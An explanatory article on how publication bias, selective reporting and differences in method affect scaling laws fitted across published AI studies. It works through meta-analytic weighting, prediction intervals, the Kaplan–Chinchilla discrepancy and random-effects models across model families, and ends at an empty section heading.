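# Publication bias in scaling laws fitted across published studies, and what it means for AI forecasts

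## What scaling laws, meta-analysis and publication bias are

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate how good future systems will be. Each of the best-known ones comes from a single team that trained many models under similar conditions. A literature-based fit is a scaling law fitted to results from several studies instead. Such fits are subject to publication bias, a problem familiar from medicine and psychology. Researchers publish good results more readily than poor ones, so the published record is not a fair sample of the work done. Most of the tools for dealing with this bias come from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate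 studies.

### Two formulas

The simplest scaling law is a learning curve, in which only the number of training examples varies. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, write the accuracy of a classifier trained on n examples as

y(n) = A + αn^β

Here y(n) is the share of cases that the classifier gets right, and A is the limiting performance, the accuracy that the curve approaches with unlimited data. The exponent β is negative, so n^β shrinks towards zero as n grows, and a more negative β makes it shrink faster. The coefficient α is also negative, which keeps the accuracy below A, and its magnitude scales the shortfall.

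In one of their simulations, Saidi and colleagues set A to 0.78, α to −1.24 and β to −0.76. With 100 examples, n^β is about 0.030, the shortfall from A is 1.24 times that, or 0.037, and the accuracy is 0.743. With 20 examples the accuracy is 0.653, and with 1,000 it is 0.773. Going from 20 examples to 100 therefore adds nine percentage points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds three. Each doubling of the data shrinks the shortfall to about 59% of its previous size, and no amount of data takes this classifier past 78%. A ceiling below 100% is normal, since a brain scan, for example, may not contain enough information to settle a diagnosis.

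For language models, researchers more often fit the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, so that lower is better. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, traces the usual two-variable form to a 2020 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training run. E is the limiting performance, the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for a finite amount of training. The exponents a and b are positive this time because the powers are in the denominator. A also has a different meaning in the loss formula, where it is a multiplier and E is the limit.

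*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. For Chinchilla, the paper's own large model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before the terms are rounded. Training compute is commonly approximated as 6 × N × D, so Chinchilla took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the smaller model would.

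These numbers are useful for little more than showing the arithmetic. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit from points in the published plots. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the printed values biased the predictions. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team probably ran fewer than 500. The main practical conclusion, that model size and data should grow in proportion, still held after the correction.

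The smaller the data exponent, the more data it takes to reduce the data penalty. Halving the penalty takes four times the data at an exponent of 1/2 and about twelve times at 0.28. Villalobos notes that theorists had often predicted a data exponent of 1 or 1/2, while measured exponents are usually below 1/2.

Forecasters often care about downstream tasks, such as question answering, that test whether a model is useful. Villalobos reports that loss is a reasonable guide to performance on these tasks only when they resemble the model's training.

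### One team's runs against everybody's results

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on one collection of text and with one measure of success. Differences between their results therefore come mostly from scale. Extrapolation from such controlled data can work very well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, researchers fitted a law to small training runs and then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The law predicted all five losses to within one percent. Extrapolation from controlled data is not always this accurate, however. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests Hoffmann's formula on language models and finds that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted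 runs grows.

Small differences in method can change the fitted law. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from training a range of language models that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each training adjustment changes over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model instead of matching it to the length of the run, as Hoffmann's team did. An analyst who pooled the two sets of data points without knowing this would confuse the effect of the schedule with the effect of scale.

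A literature-based fit involves dozens of such differences. The studies use different data, training methods and tests, and the later ones benefit from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that deliver the same performance for less compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which brings together many families of language models, finds that the relationship between performance and size varies between families. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) survey more than 50 studies and similarly conclude that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

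Saidi and colleagues draw one learning curve for a whole field of research, such as the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They explicitly assume that the average performance of all the models in the field follows the formula. That assumption could fail. For example, if the teams with the most patients also recruit the hardest cases, the field's curve will be flatter than any single team's.

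### How meta-analysis combines studies

A meta-analysis needs an estimate and a standard error from each study. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance. The analyst then averages the estimates, most commonly weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard error. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe this scheme in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for medical reviewers.

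Suppose two invented studies measure the accuracy of a diagnostic classifier. One finds 0.90 in 56 patients, with a standard error of 0.04, and the other finds 0.80 in 1,600 patients, with a standard error of 0.01. Weighting each study by one over its squared standard error gives weights of 625 and 10,000. The weighted average is 0.806, close to the larger study's result because the smaller study gets only about 6% of the total weight.

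This is a fixed-effect analysis. On its usual reading, it assumes that both studies measure the same true accuracy and differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis instead assumes that each study has its own true value, drawn from a common distribution. Statisticians call this variation in true values heterogeneity and write the distribution's standard deviation as τ (tau). Each study's weight becomes one divided by the sum of its squared standard error and τ² (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024, *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*). If τ is 0.05, the weights in the example fall to 244 and 385, and the average rises to 0.839. The large study has a smaller share of the total weight than before because, although it is very precise, it measures only one draw from the distribution.

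Publication bias can cause small studies to give systematically different results from large ones. Deeks and colleagues warn that when this happens, a random-effects analysis makes the bias worse. Scaling laws fitted across published studies usually need random effects because the studies really do differ, so the warning applies to them.

The results of the two models also need to be interpreted differently. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) gives a hypothetical example with ten studies of a drug for high blood pressure. The average effect is −0.33 on a standardised scale, where negative means that the drug works, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to −0.18. That interval describes the uncertainty about the *average* effect. The prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true effect in a new setting, runs from −0.76 to 0.09.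 So the drug almost certainly works on average, but it may not work in some settings. Riley and colleagues also checked 44 medical reviews that used random effects and found none that correctly interpreted the summary as an average.

A simple prediction interval has the form

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where M is the average, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies and is a little over 2 when there are ten. More studies shrink SE, but they do not make τ go away. An analyst with hundreds of studies could know the average almost perfectly and still be very unsure about the next case.

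Forecasting a particular new AI model requires the prediction interval, since the new model is a new draw. The usual formula for that interval assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and it can be badly misleading when there are few studies. Riley and colleagues add that the interval is best used with studies that have a low risk of bias, because otherwise the spread includes differences that the biases created.

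To apply meta-analysis to scaling laws, an analyst can either average the exponents from separate studies, as a medical reviewer averages the effects of a drug, or fit a single curve through all the studies' results, with scale as the explanatory variable. The second method is close to what Haghnejad and Farahati call meta-regression, which uses characteristics of the studies to explain why their results differ.

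### Publication bias and its neighbours

Publication bias arises when a result's chance of publication depends on what the result is. Suppose that many teams test classifiers with a true accuracy of 0.75, and that chance scatters their estimates around that value in a bell curve with a standard error of 0.06. If teams publish only scores above 0.80, about one in five will publish, and the published scores will average about 0.83. That average is about eight points too high, even though no team cheated or made a mistake.

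*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects measurements of how strongly publication favors positive results. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, a format in which the journal commits to publication before anyone knows the result. Positive results made up 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, though the gap is very large. Closer to AI, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow, and 93% of them claimed to beat the traditional methods. That figure is harder to interpret because 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the method to beat, and easy comparisons raise the success rate, as missing failures do.

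Selective reporting happens within published studies. Page, Sterne and colleagues distinguish two forms of it in *ROB-ME*, a guide to judging what is missing from a meta-analysis. Investigators may leave out a disappointing result, or they may measure something in several ways and report only the most favourable result. In machine learning, this can mean reporting only some of the benchmarks. It can also mean choosing the most favourable metric or data split, which *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* discusses in research on childhood appendicitis.

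Overfitting to the test set is a fault in the measurement. A model overfits when it picks up features of particular data that do not recur elsewhere. If developers keep adjusting a model and checking it against the same test cases, they fit it to the peculiarities of those cases, and its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. Leakage, in which information about the test data slips into training, has a similar effect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found it in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers. Publishing every study would eliminate publication bias but would not correct these inflated scores.

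In Saidi and colleagues' model, overfitting raises each score, and publication bias then removes the scores below a selection threshold, the score a result must reach to be published. Both effects shrink as the number of examples grows, so they produce similar patterns in published results. Saidi and colleagues argue that the two together explain the odd fact that published accuracy in some medical fields falls as studies get larger.

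Non-disclosure by companies is a separate problem. A company that keeps a model's size or training compute secret removes a point from the plot, possibly for reasons unrelated to the model's score. If so, the fitted curve is less precise but not biased. However, that assumption may well be wrong. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, raises the possibility that failed evaluations of commercial systems stay unpublished, in which case non-disclosure becomes publication bias.

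### Why anyone fits across studies

A controlled set of training runs is therefore usually a much better choice for anyone who can afford one, but it is expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train their largest models only once. Chinchilla used about 200 times as much compute as the largest budget in the team's main sweep of fixed compute budgets, so even its developers were extrapolating a long way. Fitting the two-variable loss formula is also more demanding than fitting loss against compute alone, because it requires near-optimal runs across a broad range of combinations of model size and training data (*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, 2026).

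Outsiders cannot repeat such work at the scale of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, but they can analyze existing results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) claims that fits across existing models require no additional training compute and can span a much wider range of scale than any single family of models. The paper also notes that families differ widely in how much performance they get from their compute, so an analyst cannot simply fit a single line of performance against compute to all of them. Still, published results are often the only data an independent forecaster has.

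## Collecting published scaling results and making them comparable

A forecaster who relies on published results has to decide what question to answer with the curve, which studies to include, and what to copy from each one. These decisions come before any curve fitting and can change the answer as much as the fitting does.

### The question and the inclusion rules

The question determines which results can be combined. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, separates laws that predict performance from laws that give the best ratio of model size to data. Averaging exponents across those two groups would be meaningless. The laws that predict performance also vary widely in the outcome they predict. Sengupta and colleagues list training loss, image recognition errors and Elo, a rating of playing strength in games, among others. A workable question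 is much narrower, such as how fast the loss of language models on web text falls with training compute.

In 2023 Villalobos published an early database of scaling laws across tasks and architectures, which he intended as a reference work. He included papers from 2015 onwards that reported empirical scaling laws, proposed better formulas or fitting methods, offered theories of scaling, or connected scaling to lower-level properties of models. These criteria suit a reference work.

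Using "reports an empirical scaling law" as the rule for including studies in a meta-analysis is risky. A team that trains models at six sizes and gets a clean line can report a scaling law, but a team that gets messy results will probably write about something else or write nothing. An analyst who collects only the reported laws could easily conclude that performance scales smoothly almost everywhere. For example, Sengupta and colleagues describe work by Ma and others on self-supervised learning from graphs (data made of linked points), in which performance fluctuated unpredictably as the data grew. That study provides no exponent, but it is evidence about how reliable scaling is. Villalobos did discuss some awkward findings, including breaks in trends that smaller experiments could not easily predict, so the problem is with the rule more than with his review.

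A better rule selects studies by their design, regardless of their results. An analyst could include every study that trained one kind of model at four or more scales and reported a score for each. This takes more searching, because many such papers never mention scaling laws, and it still misses unpublished studies.

Selection also happens within studies. Li and colleagues found that some teams dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) or outliers before fitting. There are often good reasons for this, but dropping a few points can change the fit a great deal. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main refit of Hoffmann's data because those models had very little training data for their size. Including the five runs raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and the standard error of the multiplier B from about 1,300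 to about 62,000.

The analyst should also enter each set of training runs only once. Li's survey of 51 papers includes both Hoffmann's study and Besiroglu's reanalysis of it. That is fine for a survey of research practice, but a meta-analysis that included both would count the same evidence twice.

### Exponents, raw pairs or refitted curves

The easiest result to copy from a scaling study is its exponent. Most scaling papers report one, and exponents are easy to combine in a random-effects analysis, but an exponent only has meaning within its formula. Kaplan's team described loss as a pure power of compute, with an exponent of 0.057. Hoffmann's data imply 0.155 or 0.178, depending on which published fit of the loss formula is used. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute part of this gap to the limiting loss E, which Kaplan's formula omits.

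The arithmetic is simple. When a formula includes E, the exponent describes only the reducible loss, L − E. The total loss therefore falls at a local rate of

exponent × (L − E)/L

If E is 1.82 and the current loss is 3, about 39% of the loss is reducible, and an exponent of 0.178 for the reducible loss becomes 0.07 for the total loss. Pearce and Song simulated data from Hoffmann's law, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and way of counting parameters, and then fitted Kaplan's formula to them. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to what Kaplan's team reported. So two exponents that differ by a factor of three can describe nearly the same behaviour.

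Reported coefficients also don't show how loosely the data determine them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the two-variable loss formula to four published sets of runs with the standard procedure. They then searched for other coefficients that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. Part of the spread arises because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

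Raw pairs of scale and score are much more useful. The analyst can fit one formula to all of them, and needs the individual scores to correct for a selection threshold. Some collections exist, such as the data on 485 models used in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. If a paper has no table of results, the analyst has to read the points off a figure.

Besiroglu and colleagues digitised a figure from Hoffmann's study. The position of each point gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of the loss values to about 0.01, and one axis had no tick marks. They recovered 245 points from a study with over 400 runs. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a blog post, later reported errors in their extraction, so it is worth having a second person digitise a figure independently.

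Refitting the raw data points can reveal problems that are not visible in a published exponent. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, digitised the scaling experiments for Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had used a popular method, which is to train several model sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech and colleagues repeated this and got an exponent of 0.5368 for the best amount of data. This matches Meta's published 0.537, which suggests that the digitised points were accurate. They then fitted the full loss formula to the same points. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the best number of training tokens was about 60% higher under the parabola method than under the full formula.

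The true curve isn't a parabola, so the method is biased even on noise-free data unless the two exponents in the loss formula are equal. Most of the gap in the Llama 3 data disappeared once Czech and colleagues removed compute budgets where the sampled sizes were badly centred or the curve was too flat.

One drawback of raw pairs is that points from the same study are not independent. According to Li and colleagues, the number of points fitted ranges from four to several hundred among papers that state it. If the analyst pools all the points without a term for the study, the largest study will dominate the fit.

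The remaining option is to refit the same formula to each study separately and then combine the results. This makes the exponents comparable, and the analyst can calculate their standard errors by bootstrapping, which is refitting the curve to many random resamples of the points and measuring how much the estimates vary. Refitting requires the raw pairs, so it covers no more studies than before, and a study with only a few points cannot reliably estimate five coefficients.

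Refitted results also depend on the analyst's choices. Li and colleagues refitted up to three datasets while varying the formula, the range of models, the starting values and several other settings, and every choice affected the resulting law. In one test they kept only runs with at most 18 training tokens per parameter, and at large compute budgets the fit recommended fewer than 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22.

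Refitted curves are probably the best main unit of analysis for studies with usable raw data. The reported exponents can then serve as a check. If they differ systematically between studies that share their data and studies that do not, the studies that share data are not representative of the literature.

### Missing details and missing standard errors

Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers they examined supply each kind of information. The right-hand column lists what a meta-analyst loses when a paper omits that information.

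| Information in the paper | Papers out of 51 | What the analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 | Copy an exponent |
| Description of the training setup | 40 | Separate the effect of scale from the effect of tuning |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 | Convert model sizes and compute to a common definition |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 | Tell whether two scores are on the same scale |
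| Description of the curve fitting | 28 | Repeat the fit or judge its quality |
| Analysis code | 19 | Find mistakes in the calculation |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 | Refit the curve without digitising a figure |

Similarly, Sengupta and colleagues found that 27 of 45 papers proposing scaling laws in an overlapping literature did not share their analysis code. The literature is also limited in scale. Only 13 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed trained models with more than two billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Using this literature to forecast frontier models therefore requires a long extrapolation, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law remains accurate.

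The lack of usable standard errors is the most serious problem. Most of the papers report no meaningful validation of their law, and Li and colleagues name only four that used confidence intervals and measures of fit. Without standard errors, the analyst cannot weight the studies properly, separate real differences between them from noise, or check whether the least precise studies report the best results, which is a common warning sign of publication bias. The analyst could instead weight studies by the number of models trained, but this is crude because ten models across a wide range of sizes can give a more precise estimate of an exponent than fifty models of similar size.

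A wrong standard error may be even worse than a missing one. Hoffmann's team reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected interval was roughly 50 times wider. A fixed-effect analysis would therefore give the original estimate about 2,500 times the weight of the corrected one.

### The disagreement over model size and data

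The conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams shows how much trouble these details can cause. Both teams described the best model size for a given amount of compute C as

N_best ∝ C^g

Kaplan's team estimated g, the exponent for how the optimal model size grows with compute, at 0.73, and Hoffmann's team estimated it at about 0.50. In the two-variable loss formula, minimizing the loss for a fixed compute budget gives g = b/(a + b), where a is the exponent for model size and b is the exponent for data. If a and b are equal, g is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

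The two values differ almost entirely because the studies used different methods. An analyst who had only the two values would average them to about 0.62, with a standard deviation between studies of 0.16, and that spread would look like strong evidence that language models vary in how they scale.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested Hoffmann's explanation, the learning-rate schedule, by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the setup step by step. It analyzed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

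| Setup | g on OpenWebText2 | g on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.

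Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token, understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. Kaplan's team also set the warm-up, the opening period of training in which the learning rate gradually rises, at about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed extra data to get through it, so at low budgets the best model looked smaller than it should have. The batch size was also too large for small models, leaving them only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay, which was Hoffmann's explanation, barely changed g, and the final setup reached Hoffmann's result without any decay.

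Pearce and Song explained much of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results without large experiments. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Leaving them out therefore understates the size of small models more than large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's loss formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and excluded the embeddings. This gave a g of 0.74 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.78 with Besiroglu's. They also trained five tiny models, which gave a g of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not.

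In both accounts, counting matters most, but Porian and colleagues attribute more of the discrepancy to warm-up and tuning than Pearce and Song do. Pearce and Song also list seven other studies that follow Kaplan's convention and three that count all parameters, so pooling their exponents would mix two definitions of model size.

The three methods in Hoffmann's paper also disagreed with each other. Two supported about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The third, a direct fit of the loss formula, gave a g of 0.454 and implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce that fit from the 240 points in their main analysis. Their fit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366. That made g 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and brought the ratio back to around 20. The original procedure had stopped early because Hoffmann's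 team averaged the fitting errors when it should have summed them.

Printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 also inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Hoffmann's main recommendation against various perturbations and confirmed it. But some differences between studies may well be real. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and others that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter. To tell such an effect from a difference in counting, an analyst has to record each study's data quality and counting method.

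### A coding sheet

This sheet adapts the reproducibility checklist by Li and colleagues and adds the items needed for a meta-analysis. An analyst should fill it in for every study and write "not reported" where information is missing, since the gaps may follow a pattern.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Authors, date, and any other entry that uses the same training runs |
| Reason for inclusion | Whether the study set out to fit a scaling law or merely tested several scales |
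| Models | Architecture, number of models, smallest and largest size |
| Size and compute | Whether the counts include embeddings and the last layer; whether compute is reported, estimated or, as for many closed models, missing |
| Training data | Source, amount, repetition, and range of tokens per parameter |
| Training method | Learning-rate schedule, warm-up, batch size, and whether the team tuned them for each size |
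| Outcome | Metric, test set, any transformation, and whether scores come from final or earlier checkpoints |
| Raw results | Every pair of scale and score, where it came from, and the likely reading error if digitised |
| Reported fit | Formula, unrounded coefficients, standard errors, and fitting procedure |
| Omissions | Runs that the team dropped, its reasons, and tests that it ran but did not report |

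## Fitting one model to many tasks and model families

Once the results are comparable, the analyst has to decide how much to assume the tasks have in common. The analyst can fit a single curve to all the points, fit a separate curve for each task, or compromise with a random-effects model, in which each task has its own level and exponent drawn from common distributions. The same choice arises for model families, which are groups of models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in size and amount of training.

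### One curve or many

A single curve fitted across studies can be badly wrong when the larger studies differ from the smaller ones in something besides scale. The table below shows three invented studies with two training runs each. "Error" means reducible error, the part that would disappear with unlimited data. Within each study, ten times as much data cuts the error by 21%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.10.

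| Study | Training examples | Error if larger studies have harder tasks | Error if larger studies have easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000, then 10,000 | 0.100, then 0.079 | 0.225, then 0.179 |
| B | 10,000, then 100,000 | 0.150, then 0.119 | 0.150, then 0.119 |
| C | 100,000, then 1,000,000 | 0.225, then 0.179 | 0.100, then 0.079 |
| Exponent within each study | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exponent of one line through all six points | | −0.10 | 0.16 |

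In this example, a thousandfold increase in data would halve the error on each task. If the larger studies have harder tasks, the pooled line implies that the error would double. If the larger studies have easier tasks, the pooled line is too steep and implies that only 34% of the error would remain. A line that is too steep is probably the more common problem in AI, because larger models tend to be newer and trained with better methods. Collecting more points from the same kinds of studies would not help, since the example has no noise.

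Separate curves avoid the problem, but they need a lot of data. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024), which discusses the same choice for groups of similar engineering structures, warns that separate models may be unreliable for structures with little data. Separate curves also provide no forecast for a task that nobody has tested yet.

Some analysts let the level vary but use the same exponent throughout. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) does this for models that set insurance prices. Each model family has its own multipliers for data and model size, but all families share the two exponents and the limiting loss. The paper calls the result descriptive and does not treat it as a replacement for exponents fitted to each family separately. This method would recover the correct exponent of 0.10 in both cases in the table above.

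The shared exponent becomes risky in a long extrapolation because the effect of a difference in exponent grows with scale, whereas a difference in level changes the error by the same factor at every scale. If the true exponent is 0.05 lower than the shared one, the predicted error is off by a factor of 1.12 after a tenfold scale-up and 1.41 after a thousandfold scale-up.

### The random-effects model

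A random-effects scaling model lets the exponent vary too. For result i on task j, at scale x, it has the form

y_ij = E_j + A_j × x_ij^(−b_j) + noise

log A_j = μ_A + u_j

b_j = μ_b + v_j

Here y is the error or loss, E_j is the task's limiting performance, A_j sets its level, and b_j is its exponent. The logarithm keeps A_j positive. The averages across tasks are μ_A and μ_b. Each task deviates from them by u_j and v_j, which follow bell curves centred on zero with standard deviations τ_A and τ_b. The analyst estimates the averages, the standard deviations and every task's own parameters together.

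*On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023), a paper about vibration measurements, describes this structure for straight lines. Each group has its own slope and intercept, and the model estimates their population means and variances from all the groups. The same structure works for scaling laws, because a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes once the analyst has subtracted the limit, E. The paper adds that some parameters may be better estimated as one value for the whole population. E could be such a parameter if every model family predicts the same test text, but not if the tasks are as different as translation and arithmetic.

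Setting τ_b to zero gives every task the same exponent. Making τ_A and τ_b very large amounts to fitting separate curves. The data determine where between these extremes the model ends up.

The model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose that μ_b is 0.10 and τ_b is 0.038, and that a new task's own data suggest an exponent of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04. The average gets a weight of one over τ_b², nearly the same as the task's own estimate, so the combined estimate is about 0.15. If the standard error were 0.01, the task's own estimate would get much more weight than the average, and the combined estimate would be about 0.19.

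### Forecasting a sixth task

Suppose that five tasks have exactly known exponents of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. All the variation is therefore real. The mean is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.038, and the standard error of the mean is 0.038/√5 = 0.017. For five observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78. The confidence interval for the average exponent is

0.10 ± 2.78 × 0.017, or about 0.05 to 0.15

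and the prediction interval for a sixth task is

0.10 ± 2.78 × √(0.038² + 0.017²), or about −0.02 to 0.22

For each of these exponents, the next table shows the share of reducible error that would remain after a thousandfold scale-up. Each share is 1,000^(−b), calculated from the unrounded exponent.

| | Exponent | Share of reducible error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At the average exponent | 0.10 | 0.50 |
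| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| 95% prediction interval for a sixth task | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.23 to 1.12 |

A forecaster who used the confidence interval for a new task would expect the error to fall by between 30% and 64%. The prediction interval runs from a fall of 77% to a rise of 12%. Measuring the five exponents perfectly would not narrow the prediction interval, because the uncertainty is about what kind of task the sixth will be.

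With 100 tasks and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to 0.09 to 0.11, but the prediction interval would still be 0.02 to 0.18. With five tasks, the intervals are wide partly because the spread itself is uncertain. An observed standard deviation of 0.038 from five tasks is compatible with a true τ_b between about 0.02 and 0.11.

The interval extends below zero partly because of the assumption that the exponents follow a bell curve. An analyst who is sure that scale never increases error could assume instead that the logarithm of the exponent follows a bell curve. The prediction interval would then be 0.03 to 0.34, and between 10% and 84% of the error would remain. This assumption rules out getting worse with scale, but it also makes the optimistic end of the interval much more optimistic. Five tasks are too few to tell which assumption is better.

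Both versions assume that the sixth task is drawn at random from the same population as the first five. That assumption is doubtful for a new benchmark whose designers chose its questions because current models fail them.

The average error across several tasks also follows a different curve from the error on a typical task. If the five tasks start with equal errors, a millionfold scale-up reduces their average error to 28% of its starting value, compared with 25% for a task with the average exponent. The curve for the average gradually flattens because the tasks that improve most slowly make up a growing share of the remaining error.

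### How much model families differ

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas used 485 models from more than 40 families to estimate over 1,000 scaling laws. They generally held back the largest models in a family, fitted the two-variable loss formula to the smaller ones, and compared the predicted loss of the held-back models with their actual loss. All five parameters of the formula, including the exponents, often differed dramatically between families.

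Some of the error in such predictions is unavoidable. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to about 4%, and Choshen and colleagues treat this as roughly the best accuracy to expect from a scaling law. Because much of the loss is irreducible, a 4% change is large relative to the reducible part. For Chinchilla, under Hoffmann's original coefficients, it is nearly a third of that part.

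They also tested whether scaling-law parameters fitted to one model family can be reused for another. They took the multiplier and exponent for model size from earlier work by Muennighoff and others, and estimated only the remaining parameters for each family. This lets them predict a large model's loss from training runs at a single smaller size. In the OLMo family, checkpoints of models with one billion parameters predicted the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model to within 1%. The reused parameters worked reasonably well for most families, though less well than parameters fitted to the family itself. They failed for T5-Pile, the one family with an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output.

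Long extrapolations with borrowed parameters were much less accurate. The table shows the errors for Meta's largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Size of the smaller model | Ratio of sizes | Error in the predicted loss of OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 billion | 20 | 37% |
| 13 billion | 13 | 25% |
| 30 billion | 6 | 15% |

For comparison, Choshen and colleagues assumed that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18% across the families. Borrowed parameters therefore seem useful when the new family resembles the old ones and the jump in size is modest. Forecasts of frontier models from older published families usually meet neither condition.

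The families' parameters did not vary independently. Three combinations of the five parameters accounted for 99.49% of the variation between families, and a larger multiplier nearly always came with a larger exponent. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact of the formula. The multiplier for model size is the penalty for a model with a single parameter, which is far outside the data, so a slightly steeper curve needs a much larger multiplier to pass through the same points. Measuring size relative to one billion parameters would remove much of it. A random-effects model should still let u_j and v_j correlate, because otherwise it will predict combinations of level and exponent that no family has.

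These results are also subject to selection, because the fits include only model families with usable data for at least three models, and the collection focuses on teams that shared their results. The families cover such different ranges of scale that Choshen and colleagues could not combine them into one general recommendation for planning small experiments.

### Do the exponents really vary?

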